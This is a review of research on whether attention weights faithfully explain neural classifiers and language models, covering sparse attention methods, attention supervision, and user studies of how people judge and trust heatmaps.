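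Meister and colleagues conclude that when attention was sharper, the influence of the input words on the prediction was more dispersed. They suggest that a model spreads information differently among its internal vectors when it is forced to read only a few of them. For example, a classifier reading a five-word review could attend equally to five vectors that each represent one word, or attend only to one vector into which the encoder has mixed all five words. Attention entropy is 1.61 in the first case and 0 in the second, but all five words can influence the prediction equally in both.

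Experiments with adversarial attention support the idea that encoders can move information in this way. When Meister and colleagues made an IMDb LSTM with a fixed encoder use different attention weights, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When the whole model was trained to have attention that differed just as much, accuracy stayed at 0.90, probably because the encoder had learned to put the information at the positions the new attention weighted most.

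The main evidence that influence became more dispersed is a set of correlations whose sign contradicts the conclusion. Meister and colleagues varied the sparsegen parameter $\lambda$ and correlated it with the entropy of the words' influence on the prediction:

| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

The paper defines $\lambda$ so that larger values make attention sparser. By that definition, negative correlations mean influence became more concentrated as attention became sparser. The footnote to $\lambda$ only names the type of correlation, and the appendix doesn't redefine the parameter. Reversing the scale of $\lambda$ before calculating the correlations would explain the signs, but nothing in the paper indicates that this happened.

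The direction of the effect is therefore unresolved. The evidence is stronger that influence on the prediction stayed widely spread among the words in every model and setting, so sparse attention did not reveal a small set of decisive words.

### Guessing a decision from a few words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about sparse attention. They treat an explanation as a message. An explainer selects a few words from the input, and a "layperson", here a simple linear classifier, predicts the original model's decision from those words alone. The communication success rate is the share of predictions that match the model's decision.

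The original models were recurrent classifiers for four text collections and SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy with sparse attention was within 0.9 percentage points of the softmax version on every task. The table gives the success rates for messages of 4 to 10 words.

| How the explainer picks words | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
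| At random | 69.4% | 67.3% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 75.8% |
| Largest gradients | 79.4% | 86.3% | 96.5% | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Largest softmax weights | 84.2% | 93.1% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| Largest 1.5-entmax weights | 85.2% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Largest sparsemax weights | 85.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

Sparsemax did better than softmax on four of the five tasks. But Treviso and Martins caution that success rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, and each type of attention needed its own trained classifier. Sparsemax may have done better because its classifier's decisions were easier to guess.

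The extra sparsity did not help people predict the classifier's decisions. Annotators saw the chosen words in shuffled order for 200 examples from each of two tasks. For film reviews, they guessed the classifier's decision correctly 89.25% of the time with softmax and 89% with sparsemax. For SNLI, the figures were 72% and 68.25%. When sparsemax also set the number of words shown, accuracy was 87.75% for film reviews and 72.25% for SNLI.

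Treviso and Martins use communication success as a measure of plausibility, but they also argue that zero weights make an explanation more faithful by construction. This is true of the internal vectors, since a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the mixture, but the word at that position can still affect the decision through its neighbours' vectors. Sparse attention can therefore highlight words that reveal the decision even if the model also relied on many others, which makes Treviso and Martins's results compatible with those of Meister and colleagues.

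Another of their explainers shows how far communication can depart from a model's attention. They trained it together with the layperson to choose words that would reveal the model's decision. People who saw its messages, which averaged 2.7 words, correctly guessed 96.75% of the film review decisions, more than with any attention method. On SNLI, they correctly guessed only 58%.

### Right answers from the wrong place

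*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) uses a task with a single correct place to look, which natural text rarely has. Each input has nine segments, only one of which determines the label. The model learns the labels without being told which segment matters. A focus network scores the segments, and a second network classifies their weighted average. The researchers count how often the relevant segment gets the highest score.

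They found three ways to classify almost perfectly while often attending to the wrong segment:

- The focus network treats one of the classes as background. It attends to irrelevant segments whenever that class appears, and the classifier learns to recognise the resulting average.
- The focus network is too simple to separate relevant from irrelevant segments, but the classifier compensates.
- The classifier learns to read a nearly even average of all nine segments before the focus network has learned where to look.

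Pandey and colleagues found that accuracy reached 100% in their small examples, although the relevant segment received the most attention only about 70% of the time. When the model was accurate but attended most to the wrong segment, its attention was usually spread out, so they tested whether sharper attention would help.

For the main test, they made grids of nine small photographs. One showed a car, plane or bird, and the model had to classify it. The other eight showed objects from seven other classes. The model averaged either the photographs or vectors from the sixth layer of the focus network.

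| Method | Accuracy, photographs | Right segment first | Entropy | Accuracy, layer 6 | Right segment first | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 1.03 | 95.1% | 86.2% | 1.13 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 0.81 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 0.85 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 0.49 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 1.06 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 1.27 |
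| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 0.07 | 74.5% | 86.5% | 0.12 |

Sparsemax made a large difference when the model averaged photographs but none when it averaged layer-6 vectors. The entropy penalty sharpened attention in both cases but didn't help it find the right segment more often. Spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, did help in both cases, although attention became slightly more dispersed. Sharpness therefore can't be the main reason some methods did better. The functions also change how the focus network learns, which may matter more.

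On a simpler synthetic dataset, none of the sharper methods did better than softmax, which ranked the right segment first 77.8% of the time. Hard attention ranked it first only 12.1% of the time, but its reported accuracy was 97.3%. These figures are inconsistent if the classifier receives only the top-ranked segment, as Pandey and colleagues describe, because an irrelevant segment contains almost no information about the label.

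### Tying vectors to their words

If the problem is that the encoder mixes words, training can address the vectors instead of the weights. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty that keeps each internal vector $h_t$ close to the input vector $e_t$ of its own word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength. They also tried training the encoder to predict hidden words from their context, and attaching each word's input vector to its internal vector. They then shuffled the trained models' attention weights. The table gives F-scores for one type of attention.

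| Training | SST | Loss after shuffling | IMDb | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 5.0 | 88.3 | 13.4 |
| Input vector attached | 83.7 | 4.7 | 88.3 | 14.0 |
| Tying penalty | 83.5 | 18.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Predicting hidden words | 82.8 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 26.5 |

The tying penalty lowered performance by about one point and made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights. Attaching the input vector had little effect, probably because the classifier could still use the mixed part.

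Tutek and Šnajder also calculated what each model would predict if all its attention were on a single word. In ordinary models for AG News, the average word gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89, so almost any word would have produced the same answer. Tying reduced that average to 0.62.

However, the size of the losses exaggerates the change. Tying moves neutral words close to the boundary between the classes, where a small shift can push many predictions to the same side. When the weights were made equal, the F-score of one tied model for anaemia fell from 91 to 0 because it identified no positive cases. Shuffling the weights also shows only that they affect the prediction, not that they rank the words correctly.

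The effect may weaken in deeper networks. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered the tied IMDb model's score by 21.3 points, half the drop with one layer. The ordinary model's score fell by only 1.4 points.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the mixed vectors in place but multiplied each one by a score that depends only on the word:

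$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

The model learns a score $s_{x_i}$ for each word in its vocabulary and uses the same score in every context. The test removes words in order of importance and records when the predicted class changes. With a better ranking, removing the first word should change more predictions, and it should take fewer removals overall to change the predicted class. The table shows averages over five encoders and five datasets for the simplest version of the method.

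| Ranking and type of attention | Changed by removing the top word, before → after | Share of words removed before a change, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, additive | 8.4% → 7.3% | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Attention weight, dot product | 5.4% → 4.3% | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Weight × gradient, additive | 11.7% → 14.0% | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient, dot product | 8.2% → 11.8% | 0.41 → 0.21 |

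Most of the improvement was in rankings that use the gradient, while raw weights became slightly worse at identifying the most important word. This follows from the formula, in which a word's contribution now depends on $s_{x_i}$ as well as $\alpha_i$. The gradient includes the new factor, but a heatmap of $\alpha_i$ leaves it out. The method therefore makes the model easier to explain, but not with an ordinary attention heatmap.

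### Attention entropy and bias

Attanasio and colleagues instead trained hate-speech classifiers to attend less sharply, with higher attention entropy. They reasoned that a classifier that concentrates on a few words may learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate, and that attending to more of the sentence should make it less dependent on such words.

Zayed and colleagues argue that this depends on which words the model already attends to. If a classifier puts most of its attention on "women" in a harmless tweet, spreading the attention could reduce that word's influence. But if the classifier attends mainly to an insult, spreading it could give "women" more influence.

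They therefore adjusted attention in either direction after training, by multiplying the scores by a factor $\beta$. They measured fairness with demographic parity:

$$\text{DP} = 1 - \left| p(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1) - p(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0) \right|$$

Here $\hat{y}=1$ means the classifier flags a sentence, and $z$ records whether the researchers kept or swapped its gender words. A score of 1 means the swap does not change how often the classifier flags sentences. For each model, the researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 10 and kept the one that gave the fairest results among those that lowered validation performance by less than 3%.

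On the same collection of sexist and non-sexist tweets, the best value for BERT was 0.5, which spreads attention, while the best value for the related model RoBERTa was 4, which sharpens it. Entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is fair or biased. A high fairness score can also mislead, because a classifier that flags every sentence scores 1. The limit on lost performance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

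### Removing links throughout a language model

In a recurrent classifier, sparse attention controls only the final mixture. A Transformer language model moves information between tokens only through attention, so sparse attention in every layer also limits how much the tokens' vectors can mix.

*SPARTAN* (2024) introduced a way to train such a model, originally for predicting how objects in a scene will change. It argues against the simpler approach of training with softmax and ignoring weights below a threshold afterwards. A softmax model can use any object whose weight is above zero, and the objects it needs may not have the largest weights, so a threshold may remove necessary links and keep irrelevant ones.

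SPARTAN instead gives every pair of tokens a gate that is either open or closed. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same design, counting the paths along which information can travel between tokens across several layers and penalising them during training.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, adapted the method to existing language models. The scores determine the probability that each gate is open, and the gates then multiply the ordinary attention weights:

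$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \left[A \odot \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V$$

A closed gate sets the weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates in all layers, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the model's prediction loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \leq \tau$$

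Training emphasizes closing gates more when the loss is below the limit, and predicting text more when the loss is above it.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the limit, so their perplexity rose by roughly 2% and 4%. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a text of 64 tokens, each head can connect 2,080 pairs of tokens, since a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the percentage refers to these pairs, the average GPT-2 head uses fewer than five of them.

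In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links and found a planted fact 91.9% of the time, versus 91.8% for the dense version.

The gates also reduced the attention sink, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to almost zero from layer 5 onwards.

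### Are the remaining links the ones the model uses?

By construction, a closed link contributes nothing to its head's output. To find out which open links matter, Draye and colleagues replaced the activity of heads or individual links with values from a slightly altered prompt, or with zeros or averages. They then looked for the smallest set of heads or links that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

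When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, the sparse version needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. Most of the 9 showed the clear pattern of an induction head. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

Some reduction in the number of links needed for a task is inevitable when so few links remain. But the total number of links fell by a factor of about 230 in OLMo-7B and 450 in GPT-2, while the number needed for any task fell by much less. A remaining link is therefore more likely to be needed for a given task than a link in the original model was.

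Draye and colleagues also traced how features inside GPT-2 influence each other through attention. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Checking each connection is practical in the sparse model but difficult in the original.

This is much stronger evidence than a sharp heatmap from an ordinary model, because it combines exact zeros with interventions on the remaining links. Draye and colleagues acknowledge that the attention weights are still not a complete explanation. The effect of an open link also depends on the vector it carries.

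The links also explain only the retrained model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2, only 40% to 50% were the same. Individual links overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Training reorganised the computation rather than just removing unused connections.

Barez and colleagues take the small loss in performance as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The low overlap suggests only that a model can learn to do without most of its links, though the original model may still have been using them. Draye and colleagues note that limiting a trained model to its strongest links, without retraining, immediately damages its performance. An auditor who wants to use the sparse links to explain a system's decisions would therefore need the system to run the sparse model.

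## What people conclude from attention maps

People tend to judge an attention map by whether it highlights the words they would have looked at themselves. A map can highlight those words even when the model relies on others or gives a wrong answer. Few experiments involve human readers. In 2020, Tutek and Šnajder wrote that research on attention as explanation "sorely lacks evaluation methods that include humans in the loop".

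### Sensible heatmaps that miss the influential word

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained recurrent networks to judge what one party in a sentence feels about another. Given "I respect my collaborator" and the parties "I" and "my collaborator", the model should answer "positive". Annotators had marked the words that express the feeling, here "respect". One version of the model learned its attention from the sentiment labels alone. A version with supervised attention was also penalised when its attention differed from an even spread over the marked words.

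Crowd workers compared heatmaps from the ordinary and supervised attention versions on MPQA, a collection of texts with annotated opinions. They saw only sentences that both versions had classified correctly with confidence above 0.5. In about 700 judgements, they called the ordinary attention sensible 87.9% of the time and the supervised attention 93.3%. They preferred the supervised heatmap in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

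Zhong and colleagues then masked each word in turn to find the one whose absence lowered the model's confidence most. If attention is faithful, this word should have one of the highest attention weights.

| Collection and attention | Average rank of the most influential word | Weight on the words ranked above it |
|---|---|---|
| MPQA, supervised | 16.98 | 0.69 |
| GFBF, ordinary (correct predictions) | 8.46 | 0.78 |
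| GFBF, supervised (correct predictions) | 2.02 | 0.10 |

On MPQA, the supervised attention was plausible but not faithful. People approved of almost all the heatmaps, but a reader who checked words in order of attention weight would have needed to check 17 on average to find the most influential one.

Zhong and colleagues call the MPQA result worse than chance because they expect the words ranked above the influential word to hold 0.5 of the total weight when attention is random. But that figure applies only when the weights are nearly equal. If a model divides its weight equally among 4 of 30 words, the words ranked above a randomly picked word hold 0.87 of the weight on average. Average ranks have a similar problem, since checking the words of a 33-word sentence in random order would also take 17 attempts on average. The supervised attention was clearly a poor guide, but it may not have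 been worse than chance.

On GFBF, a collection of sentences about who helps or harms whom, supervision made attention more plausible and more faithful. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the ordinary model attended to "Medicare", while the supervised model attended to "hurt". Marking the relevant words in just 100 training examples lowered the average rank to 2.06. Zhong and colleagues suspect that supervision failed on MPQA because annotators marked longer passages there, including words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

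### Trust in a bird classifier

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether heatmaps help people when the heatmaps reflect what influences the model's output. They chose image classification because earlier studies had found that heatmaps correlate with feature importance in that setting, unlike in Jain and Wallace's text classifiers. They used VGG-16 to identify bird species.

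They recruited 180 psychology students with no background in computer vision and assigned them to nine groups. Five groups saw heatmaps, each made by a different method. Three saw other kinds of explanation, and the last saw only the images and the model's predictions. After this introduction, participants predicted whether the model would classify further images correctly. Akula and Zhu measured:

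- **Justified positive trust:** the share of correctly classified images for which the participant expected a correct answer.
- **Justified negative trust:** the share of misclassified images for which the participant expected a mistake.
- **Reliance:** a score proportional to the sum of the two.

Always trusting the model does not raise a participant's reliance score, which is the sum of two accuracies: how often they predict the model's correctness accurately when it is right, and how often when it is wrong. A participant who always expects a correct answer gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, the same total as someone who flips a coin and gets 50% on each. The total rises only if the participant can tell the model's successes from its failures.

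None of the heatmap groups differed significantly in trust or reliance from the group without explanations. Two other methods did significantly better than the heatmaps. One measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to the decision, and the other identifies what change to the image would alter the decision. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

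In another test, participants saw predictions and explanations from three networks of different quality and rated each network's reliability. All three networks had classified the chosen images correctly, so participants could tell them apart only by their explanations. The heatmaps did not help participants do this either.

Akula and Zhu conclude that attention cannot serve as an explanation, but their experiment used heatmaps from attribution methods such as layerwise relevance propagation, applied to VGG-16, a convolutional network without an attention layer. The results are therefore evidence about heatmaps in general. The experiment also tests whether heatmaps help novices, not whether they are faithful, and a novice may be unable to use even a perfectly accurate map. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

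*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that image heatmaps had no effect on people's performance more often than they improved it. The heatmaps also led people to assume the system was right, even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain.

### Comparing attention with where people look

*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared a model's attention with eye-tracking data from people reading sentences for a sentiment task. With a window of four words, the words that the model and the readers focused on overlapped by about 50% in one dataset and 40% in another. Both overlaps were higher than with random attention.

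Image attention maps are often compared with a dataset in which people answered questions about blurred pictures and sharpened only the regions they needed. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (Martins, Niculae and colleagues, 2020) used this dataset to test whether sparse attention is more like human attention. The paper compared softmax and sparsemax with TVmax, a version of sparsemax that also penalises differences between neighbouring regions and so tends to select whole objects.

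| Attention function | Correlation with human attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.33 | 70.56% |
| Sparsemax | 0.32 | 70.40% |
| TVmax | 0.37 | 70.70% |

Sparsity alone did not make the maps more human-like. Selecting connected regions helped a little, probably because people look at objects rather than scattered patches. The higher correlation shows only that the maps are more plausible, though Martins and colleagues take it as a sign of better interpretability.

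Ordinary training doesn't require a network's attention to match human attention. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the differences between the two to training objectives, which measure errors but not the attention behind each decision. But it found that networks classified similar-looking categories better when their attention was closer to that of humans.

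### Predicting when a model will be right

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested people using real attention weights from a Transformer that answers questions about images. Participants saw an image and a question, with or without an attention map, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. They were right 57.18% of the time without the map and 56.87% with it.

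Participants expected a correct answer more often when the attention map highlighted the regions that people need to answer the question. But the model attended to those regions almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so this was not a good way to predict its accuracy. In one example, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a pickup.

The table shows the correlation between three kinds of attention map and human attention.

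| Attention map | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last layer's heads | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Single head chosen to separate right from wrong answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Map trained to imitate human attention | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Training a map to resemble human attention made it much more plausible but not much more informative, because it highlighted sensible regions even when the answer was wrong. Ray and colleagues therefore added a second map that highlights regions where the model is likely to make a mistake. This second map and improved attention maps together raised participants' accuracy to about 60%.

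### Medical experts and highlighted abstracts

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each classify 200 research articles by study type, with help from a Transformer that was highly accurate at the task. Except in a control condition without highlighting, the abstracts showed the last layer's attention weights, averaged over heads. A larger weight gave a word a darker background, darker text or a longer bar underneath, depending on the condition.

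The experts gave the highlighted words low ratings for helpfulness, at most around 3 out of 5. They rated the model's predicted probability higher, with an average above 4 for every type of article. For systematic reviews, the highlights averaged 2.58 as background colour but only 1.75 as bars, although bars show the size of a weight more precisely. The way a map is drawn can therefore change its rating even if the weights are calculated the same way.

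Background colour also scored lowest for mental demand. But the experts felt most successful and least frustrated without any highlighting, perhaps because they already knew the standard interface. These results come from only five people and measure how helpful the display seemed, not whether it improved their classifications. Averaging the last layer's heads may also have hidden individual heads that were more informative.

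Readers can misjudge the importance of coloured words even when the colours are accurate. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) tested whether features unrelated to a word's score affect how important people think the word was to the model. For example, a long word has a larger coloured area than a short one with the same score. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed that word length, capitalisation and grammatical role affect people's judgements, even when the scores are random.

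### Are sharper maps more persuasive?

Some researchers assume that concentrated maps are more convincing. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposed measuring a heatmap's sparsity as its largest value divided by its mean, and suggested that sparsity could affect how users perceive the heatmap. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, makes the stronger claim that sparsity can significantly influence understanding and trust. It bases this claim on the argument that focused maps are less ambiguous, not on an experiment.

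In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), fifteen annotators compared heatmaps from an ordinary recurrent network with those from a network trained to make its internal vectors less alike. They preferred the second network's heatmaps on all four datasets. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), that network's attention was more focused and fell less on punctuation, so the annotators may have preferred its choice of words rather than its focus. One of the three questions also asked which heatmap highlighted only the important words, which favors a concise map.

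The most direct evidence comes from images. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether heatmaps captured a given object. Each trial showed one heatmap in nine display settings, and participants selected every version that they thought captured the object. They accepted low-entropy maps more often, especially when the maps covered more than the object.

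This result is limited as evidence about attention. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the values in a map vary, which is not the same as attention entropy, although low scores usually went with concentrated regions. Maps with low entropy also look similar in all nine settings, so a participant who accepts one version is likely to accept the others. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 versions when a map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little, so they did not simply prefer small highlights. The task measured how well a map fit an object, not whether participants trusted a prediction.

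Showing fewer words does not consistently help people guess a model's decision. Treviso and Martins showed people words chosen by 1.5-entmax attention. When the model classified film reviews, people guessed 89.25% of its decisions correctly from the top 5 words and 86.5% from all the words with nonzero weights, 27 on average. When it judged whether one sentence follows from another, they guessed 70% correctly from 4 words and 75.25% from about 13.

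Sharpness alone does not make people trust an attention map, since the students in Pruthi and colleagues' study distrusted very sharp maps of irrelevant words. No one has tested whether sharpness makes a sensible map more persuasive. An experiment could do so by multiplying the attention scores by different factors for display only, which would change the sharpness but not the model's answer or the ranking of the words. If sharper maps raised people's trust in right and wrong answers equally, they would be more persuasive without helping people tell which answers were right.

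### What approval can establish

A high rating shows that people find a display clear and that it matches their expectations, which is useful for designing an interface. But raters who see only a sentence, an answer and a heatmap can compare the heatmap only with their own reading of the sentence. If a model classifies a review by its punctuation, a faithful heatmap will highlight the punctuation and probably get a low rating.

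Asking people to predict a model's behaviour from its attention map is a harder test, because the model's answers can prove them wrong. If they predict well, the map contains information about those answers, but that information may not come from the process that produced them.

Ray and colleagues scored each kind of attention map by how much its match with human attention differed between right and wrong answers. People predicted the model's correctness better on sets of examples with higher scores. Ordinary attention scored 0.4 and the best single head scored 3.87. An artificial map with a blob in the centre of every image scored 2.35. The score rose to 14.51 when a separate network placed the blob in the centre if it predicted a right answer and randomised the map otherwise.

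The second kind of blob is a working version of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. It could help users predict whether an answer is right, although it contains no information about which parts of the image the model used.
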